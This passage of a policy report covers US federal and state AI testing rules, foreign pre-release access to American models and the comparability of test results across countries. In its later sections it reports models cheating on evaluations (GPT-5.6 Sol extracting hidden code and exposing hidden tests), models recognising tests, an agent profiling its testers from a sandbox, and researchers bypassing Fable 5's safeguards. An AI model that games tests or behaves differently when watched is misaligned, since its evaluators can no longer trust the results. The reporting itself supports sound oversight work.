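The US federal government tests models before release only if the developer volunteers. On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

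A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order says this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the agencies finished the framework by the deadline and were discussing next steps. The White House announced this on 3 August but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.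 If a developer told a foreign government that its model had been through the process, that government could not tell how hard the tests were.

CAISI's agreements with developers are separate and cover more than hacking. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they allow tests before and after release, including in classified environments, and that evaluators from other agencies can take part. In *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the large companies. The NSA's director does not have to consult CAISI's parent department, Commerce, when setting the cyber threshold, so CAISI has no guaranteed say in which models qualify, even though it has the most published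 experience of testing models of any federal body.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee responsibility for the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single test method, so two companies could meet their commitments with very different checks.

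Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers that had one in May. A foreign government would need to check which American assurances apply to each company's models.

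New York's legislators cited uneven disclosure as a reason for making some duties compulsory. They found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information.

The table compares the two newest state laws with the federal cyber framework and the accord. California's law is broadly similar to those of the other states.

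| | New York and Illinois | Federal cyber framework | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | More than 10^26 training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Hacking ability above a classified threshold, if the developer takes part | A company's signature |
| Who tests | The developer, under its own framework; Illinois adds a yearly audit of compliance | Federal agencies | The developer; an outsider checks its controls |
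| When evidence is due | By deployment; summaries on internal use every three months | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and deployment |
| Who sees it | The public, with redactions; the state sees summaries on internal use | Federal agencies, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" | The company's internal team and board committee |
| What the authority can do | Sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Nothing if the developer declines | Nothing, because the accord is not enforceable |

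### One model under several rules

Suppose a US developer with more than $500 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the states' threshold. The developer has signed the accord and has an agreement with CAISI. It plans to give the model to a few cybersecurity companies on 1 February 2027 and sell it worldwide over the internet from 1 March.

| Date | What the developer provides | To whom |
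|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | A disclosure statement and a share of the administrative costs | New York and Illinois |
| Every three months | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | New York and Illinois, in confidence |
| From 2 January | Early access, if it volunteers and the model is good enough at hacking | Federal agencies |
| By 1 February | A transparency report | The public |
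| From 1 March | Information or access to the model, if the Commission demands it | European Commission |
| After a critical safety incident | A report within 72 hours, or 15 days in California | The three states |
| From 2028 | A yearly audit | The public and Illinois, with redactions |

In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, with no evidence about safety. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

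The contacts that developers file with Illinois could be useful to other governments, because the main contact must answer questions about the act from "other governmental entities" as well as the state. Illinois will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but without their contact details. A foreign agency trying to report a problem would have to ask Illinois whom to call.

The developer could share the model with the federal government from 2 January, 30 days before the cybersecurity companies get it. If the NSA decided that the model's hacking ability was too weak to qualify, this process would end, although CAISI could still test the model for other dangers under its own agreement. Even if the model qualified, the developer could decline to hand it over.

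The transparency report is due on 1 February, a month before the public launch, because New York and Illinois define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, and cybersecurity companies that work with the model would be using it. A developer that thinks of 1 March as its release date could easily miss the earlier deadline. If the developer gave the model to UK AISI purely for testing, no report would be due, because both laws exempt access for evaluation. Illinois also exempts access mainly for research, but New York does not, so giving a university access for research could require a report only in New York.

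If a model released in Europe has systemic risk under the AI Act, its developer must meet the act's duties for such models, and the Commission can use its enforcement powers to demand information, access or changes. In the United Kingdom, pre-release testing depends on the developer's agreement. A public launch in China requires a security assessment and filing first, so a developer in a hurry might not launch there.

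If the same developer had released the model in November 2026, only California's law would have been in force among the three state laws. Illinois will not require a safety framework until 2028, a year after SB 315 takes effect. The 2027 launch would still need one because New York's requirement will already apply.

### Evidence the developer could use twice

The developer could do most of the state paperwork once, because the requirements overlap. New York and Illinois both accept a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. Illinois wants the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which New York would presumably accept too. The developer could send both states the same internal-use summary every three months. Both also ask for the same facts about an incident: its date, why it qualifies and a short description. If the developer sent that report to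 California at the same time, it would arrive 12 days before California's deadline.

A single audit might also satisfy both Illinois and the accord. Illinois' rules call for a third party to assess the company's internal controls and its compliance with the law, and the accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator to check whether the controls work. One firm could do both in one visit if it met Illinois' rules on expertise and independence.

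The developer can reuse its own tests more easily than other evidence. It could run one set of biological tests, summarise the results for the public and give the European Commission more detail. The Commission might not find those tests adequate, however. SB 315 lets the state accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, but not foreign ones. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would have accepted the EU's Article 56 requirements in some cases.

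The federal cyber results are much harder to reuse. The benchmarking process is classified, and the executive order lets the agencies decide what they share with developers and researchers. The developer might not get enough detail for its transparency report, let alone permission to send the results to the EU. It would then have to run or commission a second set of hacking tests for everyone else, even if both sets measured the same ability.

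New York and Illinois differ in how freely their officials can share the information they receive. New York officials can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at their discretion, and the state's law does not limit these to American ones. Illinois law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports. An Australian agency might therefore get a report from New York about an incident that affected Australia, but it has no clear way to get one from Illinois.

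### Duplication and real disagreement

The three state laws mostly duplicate one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law has the same structure as the earlier ones, apart from additions such as the audit. Filing similar forms in several states wastes some staff time and money, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford it. None of the states runs its own tests, so the overlap does not delay releases through repeated testing. Common forms would remove most of the extra work without requiring any state to change its AI policy.

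The choice of trigger is a more serious difference. Computing power is easy to count, and developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A specialised hacking model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be at half the states' threshold but might still qualify for the federal cyber tests. A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would fall under the state laws and outside the federal framework.

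California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). A fixed threshold will cover more models as training gets cheaper. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 may be well behind the frontier by then.

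A capability threshold avoids both problems, but somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rule applies. The NSA's threshold is also classified, so it is hard for a developer to know in advance whether its model is covered. The two approaches would work well together. Governments could use computing power to choose which models get a quick test, then use the results to choose which need a longer one. They would still have to agree on which dangers to test for, and the federal framework covers only hacking.

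The states and the federal government also disagree about secrecy. The states want developers to publish their results unless there is a reason to redact them, while benchmarks are secret from the start under the federal framework. There are good reasons to hide some cyber results, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers, and a published threshold would show rivals what worries the NSA. But the White House has also withheld the framework itself, though it could probably describe who does the testing, how long it takes and what happens afterwards without giving attackers much help.

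The deepest disagreement is about whether a government should be able to stop a release. Executive Order 14409 rules out using its framework for mandatory licensing, and its opening section says the administration does not want to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Supporters can point out that CAISI has tested models without a law compelling developers to take part. Companies may also share more with a government that cannot use the results to block their products. But when participation is voluntary, a company can stop cooperating if a result might be embarrassing, which is when an outside test matters most.

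The EU has given its regulator powers that do not depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, and China requires steps before a public launch. Even if governments shared test results, they would still disagree about what to require of developers. Two governments could accept the same finding about a model's hacking ability, and one could use it to demand changes while the other left the decision to the developer.

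### Learning from different rules

One argument for keeping some of these differences is that nobody yet knows which rules work best, and if every government adopted the same ones today, they might all make the same mistake. Illinois can try yearly audits while other governments watch. DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois law the only AI law in the United States with a third-party audit requirement, but Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations, and a draft federal bill would have the government license such bodies to audit large frontier developers. The case for copying the Illinois audits will be stronger if they reveal broken promises that the transparency reports missed, but if they mostly produce paperwork, other governments can avoid the expense.

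This argument is strongest for procedures such as audits, where a bad choice wastes money and time. It is much weaker for the most dangerous models. If one country's light rules let a model cause a disaster, people in other countries may be harmed before their governments can learn from the mistake.

Governments also have to wait to find out how well these laws work. New York's rules are similar to California's because New York copied them, but it signed its amendments less than three months after California's law took effect, which was too soon to know whether that law worked. Illinois' first audits are due from 2028 and its first annual incident report by January 2029. By then, developers will probably have released several generations of models.

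Comparing the results will be difficult as well. The same large developers operate in all three states, and a company that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to take the 15 days that California allows. If reporting improves, it will be hard to tell which law was responsible. Disasters with more than 50 victims are also rare, so the number in each state will be very weak evidence of whose rules are better.

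Regulators could compare how many serious faults developers found before release, how quickly they fixed them and how often auditors caught a broken commitment. That will not be easy under current laws, because New York and Illinois will publish incident data only in anonymous, aggregated form, and developers can redact the audit reports. Governments would have to share more detailed records in confidence to learn much from one another's rules.

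## Which governments get to test a model before release

A foreign government that wants to test an American model before launch needs the developer's consent and, as events in 2026 showed, the US government's. In June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked two companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. UK AISI is the best-funded body of its kind, so if it can lose early access, institutes with less money and fewer connections can too.

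### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and offered it only to approved partners. It had given American testing bodies early access, but not UK AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

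On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico relied on an unnamed senior American official and one other person familiar with the matter, according to a Greek account of the story, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

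According to Mint, the American official said the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before partners received them. The official also said this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's early test of Astra, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing Astra by then. If they had, the policy was that the United States went first, and British testers could still test a model before release if the developer left enough time.

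Testing one after another can still leave later governments too little time for a thorough test. Suppose a developer allows 30 days for outside testing before launch, and American agencies use the first 20. UK AISI would have ten days left, enough for light automated tests and perhaps some expert red-teaming, but not for its deepest tier of testing.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The next day, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that Britain would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. The Telegraph gave more credit to Narayan's own lobbying. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать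 ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), a Russian summary of the Telegraph story, says the restored access covers models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump and the two companies in the dispute did not immediately answer Reuters' questions.

| Claim | Who supports it | How firm it is |
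|---|---|---|
| Anthropic did not give UK AISI Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete, in a letter to Parliament | On the record |
| The White House asked for new models to be held until a US review | Unnamed American and British officials | Well supported, but anonymously |
| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have complied | Unproven |
| The White House dropped the request | Narayan, and the Telegraph | On the record from the British side only |
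| UK AISI had early access again by November | OpenAI, about one of its models | On the record for that model |

The third claim affects whom Britain should negotiate with. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners, which suggests that the government had a say in the list. But Mythos 5.1 came out more than three weeks before the request became public, and it is unclear when the White House first made that request. According to ITPro, British officials described to the Financial Times a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. If the officials are right, a promise from the White House would solve only part of the problem.

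The best evidence that access has resumed is UK AISI's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. The institute tested it and GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network called Zero Energy and published the results on 1 December. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said the institute had used a pre-release version. This does not show whether Anthropic has also resumed sharing its Mythos models.

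When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### The order of June 2026

The US government had intervened between an American developer and foreign users before the September request. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

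On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an order to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter.

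This order led to the suspension of Fable 5. It applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the following day.

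Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds:

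- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. The second concerns a limited set of countries, while the order covered every foreign person. Both also require an export. A user who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the model's parameters or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*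 concludes that the order's legal backing was novel and uncertain.

Commerce could cite distillation, which means training one model on another's replies to a huge number of questions. If enough access lets a rival copy a model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer of the technology. But Commerce has said before that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

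The evidence of danger is disputed too. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. If that is correct, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

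In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that CAISI was responsible for such assessments. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Four members of Congress from both parties had already asked for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

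The order would have applied to foreign testers, although they were not its target. In the weeks before launch, UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards by attacking them with Anthropic's consent. Once the letter arrived, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let the institute continue. A foreign institute could therefore lose access to a model halfway through a test, on the same day as every other foreign user and with no chance to object.

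The September request had no such legal force, as far as anyone has reported, but after June a company could not safely ignore it. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers in late June after a government request. A developer that gives a foreign institute early access takes a risk with its own government.

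### Access for other governments

Governments other than those of the United States and Britain have had much less documented early access to models. Anthropic's account of the testing before Fable 5's launch names the US government, UK AISI and private organisations, but no other government. According to De Zoete's letter, no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release. If so, neither the EU's AI Office nor the institutes of Japan, Canada, Singapore and Australia had tested it by then.

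*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten other countries that have set up organisations like UK AISI, often with British help. These bodies can work on methods together and test any model the public can use or download, but that gives them no more access than a university with a good computing budget. They learn what a closed model can do at about the same time as its first customers, and they usually have to test it with its safeguards on.

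The AI Office has a stronger legal position, because the European Commission can compel a developer to give access to a model. But that power is most useful once the model is on sale in Europe, which is too late for a pre-release test. It may be useless for a model like Mythos 5.1, because a developer that supplies only American organisations can argue that the model never entered the European market.

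The Commission's power could also conflict with American export controls. This did not happen in June because the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against Anthropic. If Commerce issued a similar order now for a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could demand access that American law forbade the developer to give. The developer would have to get a licence or risk a fine, and withdrawing the model from Europe might not end the developer's duties for the period when it was on sale. A standing exemption for the AI Office would avoid this, but the Commission would have to ask Commerce for it.

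### Reasons to refuse, and the replies

The risk of theft is the most serious reason to limit which governments test a model. Foreign institutes want to test the version without safeguards, which a hostile intelligence service would also want. Each additional institute gives attackers another set of staff and computers to target. The usual reply is that testers do not need a copy of the model. If it stays on the developer's servers, a thief who breaks into an institute gets a password that the developer can cancel.

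This reply is good but incomplete, because a thief could do harm before anyone noticed the stolen password, and a dishonest tester could use the access for distillation. A cap on the number of questions would limit both, but serious tests require heavy use of the model. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in UK AISI's Zero Energy exercise used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A cap low enough to stop distillation would probably also stop that test.

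Foreign institutes also have to contain the models they test. In the Zero Energy exercise, a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the simulated network, which gave them a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Nothing escaped, but UK AISI is one of the most experienced testers in the world. A developer could reasonably ask to inspect an institute's network before giving it access to a model with its safeguards off, and should ask the same of American testers, who can make the same mistakes.

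The official's argument for repairing American systems first is reasonable when a model can find flaws that nobody has fixed, but it applies equally to Britain. In a speech reported by NDTV Profit, Narayan said frontier models had already helped two government pilot schemes find over 1,000 possible security flaws. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. While only American officials have a model, allied governments cannot use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

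How much danger that week poses to other countries depends on who else can use the model. While only the developer and a few officials can use it, other countries face little danger apart from theft or an accident inside the company. The danger grows once dozens of American companies have it. The United States could reduce the danger to its allies by letting them test at the same time, since a British test does not give attackers access to the model. It would lose only its head start in learning about flaws in its own networks, and the two governments could agree to tell each other about those flaws before anyone else.

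Developers also worry about trade secrets. A model's raw reasoning can help a competitor train its own model, and an official who spends months studying one company's system may later work for another. A foreign government may also want to help its own AI companies. Contracts can bar testers from passing on what they learn, and most tests of dangerous capabilities don't require knowing how the company trained its model. Testers would find it harder to do without the raw reasoning, which UK AISI and Apollo Research used to discover that Astra often suspected it was being tested.

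Governments keep some tests classified because a question about a nerve agent, for example, can reveal what a weapons laboratory knows, and a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to do well on them. The US government's cyber benchmarks are secret, so American officials may tell an ally that a model passed without being able to show how. They could share the questions with officials who hold the right security clearance, which would help Britain more than most countries. For other countries, testers could build an unclassified set of questions of similar difficulty and publish how closely its results match those from the secret set.

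Export controls are a legal obstacle that the US government created and can remove. On 26 June, two weeks after the original order, Commerce exempted trusted partners and their foreign employees. It could similarly exempt named foreign institutes in advance, so that a new order would not interrupt their tests. The White House would first need to decide whom it trusts, which has not gone smoothly even at home. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described uncertainty in September about the programme that gives companies early access to advanced models.

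Countries that cannot get access have to rely on a foreign test they cannot inspect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 new models have a serious hidden danger. A foreign institute catches 80 of them and never raises a false alarm, so it gives clean reports to the 900 safe models and to 20 dangerous ones. A model with a clean report would then have a 2.2% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before the test.

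If the institute's government hid 30% of its bad findings to protect a domestic company, another 24 dangerous models would appear clean. The chance that a model reported clean is dangerous would rise to 4.7%, more than double. A clean report would still be worth having, but the country receiving it couldn't tell from the report whether findings had been hidden. It could learn something by sending its own questions for the foreign institute to include, or by repeating part of the test after the public launch, though by then its citizens would already be using the model.

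### Testing without handing over the model or the questions

Several methods let an outsider test a model while each side keeps some of its secrets. They differ mainly in what each side sees and whom it has to trust.

| Method | What the tester sees | What the developer sees | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Answers, and reasoning if the developer agrees | The questions, unless it agrees not to record them | The developer |
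| Visit to the developer | Answers, records and staff explanations | The testers at work, and usually their questions | The developer, and the visitors |
| Secure enclave | Only the results both sides agreed to release | That a test took place, and perhaps its result | The chip's maker, and whoever holds the machine |
| Cryptographic proof | Answers, with proof of which model gave them | The questions | The software that makes and checks the proof |

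With **remote access**, the tester sends questions over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. Outside evaluators already work this way, and this method is the cheapest to extend to more countries. The terms can set how many questions the tester may ask, whether the safeguards are off, and what the developer may record. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to catch misuse, and a government with secret test questions would want an exception.

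The tester also cannot be sure which model it is testing. A developer could supply a slightly safer version than the one it plans to sell, deliberately or by mistake. The institute can save a set of answers and ask the same questions after launch, but different answers could result from the public version's filters or from legitimate changes to the model. The developer or its government can end the arrangement at any time.

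Foreign testers can visit the developer and work on its machines under its security rules. The model stays on site, and the testers can ask an engineer why a run failed. Anthropic has promised that its staff will work beside US government evaluators during tests, and developers could do the same for foreign evaluators. Visits suit work that needs few people and a lot of explanation. They are expensive for a small institute, and a developer would not want to host many delegations in the month before a launch.

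A government with classified test questions may prefer to test the model in its own facilities. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which protects the questions but requires the developer to trust officials with the model. This will be much harder to arrange abroad, because sending a copy of a model's parameters to another country looks like an export even on a narrow reading of the law. Having foreign testers visit the United States does not avoid the legal problem, because the June order also covered foreign nationals inside the country. A British tester in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have needed a licence too.

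A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps programs and data encrypted, even from the machine's owner. The developer and the tester first agree on a testing program and inspect it. The chip then produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded. Once both sides have checked that statement, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly.

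This comes closest to what both sides want. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried it on a small scale with Anthropic and UK AISI, using a public model in place of a secret one. A frontier model would be harder to secure because it runs on many chips at once, all of which need protection. Attackers with physical access to the machine are another problem. In 2025, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from enclaves on Intel and AMD server chips using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A developer would therefore want the machine in its own building, while a foreign government would want it elsewhere. They might settle on a guarded site run by a third party.

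Enclaves suit some tests better than others. They would work well for a list of 500 secret biology questions with fixed answers, but not for Zero Energy, because the model had to attack a whole network of Windows machines and the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. If the enclave releases only a score, nobody can read the transcript to find out whether the model refused, misunderstood the task or guessed that it was being tested. The two sides could agree to release a few transcripts, but each one would expose some of the questions.

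**Cryptographic proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Before the test, the developer gives the testing institute a digital seal on the model's parameters, which the developer cannot later change. It then returns each answer with a proof that the sealed model produced it. After launch, the developer can use the same seal to prove that the public is getting the model the institute tested. This fixes the main weakness of remote access, but it does not hide the institute's questions from the developer. Methods that can hide them, such as calculating on encrypted data, are slower still.

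Speed is the main difficulty. A research system called zkLLM, published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are probably far larger. If each proof covered 2,000 tokens, proving a single median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would take more than 36,000 proofs, or over a year on one machine at that speed. A tester could instead ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, which would take much less computing and still make cheating risky. But a proof shows only that the right model gave the answer, not that the questions were good or that the tester drew out the model's full abilities.

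For the next few years, most foreign testers will probably have to use remote access, perhaps with visits for tests that need more explanation and enclaves for short lists of secret questions. That combination would deal with much of the worry about theft, trade secrets and classified content. It would not help an institute whose access the American government had blocked. An enclave that released only a score might fall outside even Commerce's broad reading of an export, since no foreigner would use the model, but no developer has yet had a reason to test that argument.

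## Making test results comparable between countries

A government that gets early access to a foreign model, or an ally's report on it, still has to interpret the test results. Two institutes can test the same model for the same danger and publish very different scores because one gave the model better tools, allowed more attempts or graded the answers more leniently. Anyone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a difference between them comes from the model, the test or luck.

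### What two testers have to agree on

Testers in different countries need to run the same version of the model in the same way. Hosting companies sometimes limit how much text a model can take in at once, or store its parameters less precisely to save memory. NAAIMES, an international network of ten government bodies, warns in its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts. It advises evaluators to try a few questions first and to investigate if their scores are far from those the developer published.

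The testers must also agree on whether safeguards are on and how to count refusals. If one country counted refusals on OpenAI's biology questions as correct answers and another did not, they would seem to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra had passed the expert baseline, though neither had made a mistake.

The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, controls what tools the model can use, what it can remember and how long it can work. AISI pointed out in 2024 that limited time for elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities) also affects how well testers can compare models. A model that got four weeks of elicitation may look more dangerous than an equally capable one that got four days.

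The number of attempts can change a score even more. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, a tester who reports the average will publish 30%, while one who allows five attempts and counts the task as solved if any of them works will publish about 83%. This is because the chance of five independent failures is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Testers can mark multiple-choice answers automatically, but they often use a second AI model to judge open-ended ones. NAAIMES recommends using the same judge and marking guide for every model in a comparison, and checking a sample of the judge's decisions against human ones. Some variation is unavoidable. Testers can set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, to zero and still get different answers to the same question because of how the host groups requests.

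The hardest condition to hold constant is whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Evaluators can count how often a model says it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without saying so. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. Two institutes with equally good tasks could get different behaviour from the same model because one had built a more convincing simulation.

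### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into the scoring problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a task's length is the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day.

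Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work. The estimate of Sol's ability depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
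|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A smaller, invented example shows how much the rule for counting cheating matters. On ten long tasks, a model solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the tester discards the four tasks. Discarding tasks also leaves less evidence. For Sol, it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is extremely uncertain.

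The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the tester wants to know. A customer who needs working code would count cheating as failure, although this may understate what the model could have done honestly. A government worried about hacking might care more about the cheating itself, since breaking into a test's hidden files is close to the skill it wants to measure.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art. An authority that received only "11.3 hours" would not know about METR's reservations or the other evidence it used.

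Agreeing on a scoring rule would solve only part of the problem, because METR thinks the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

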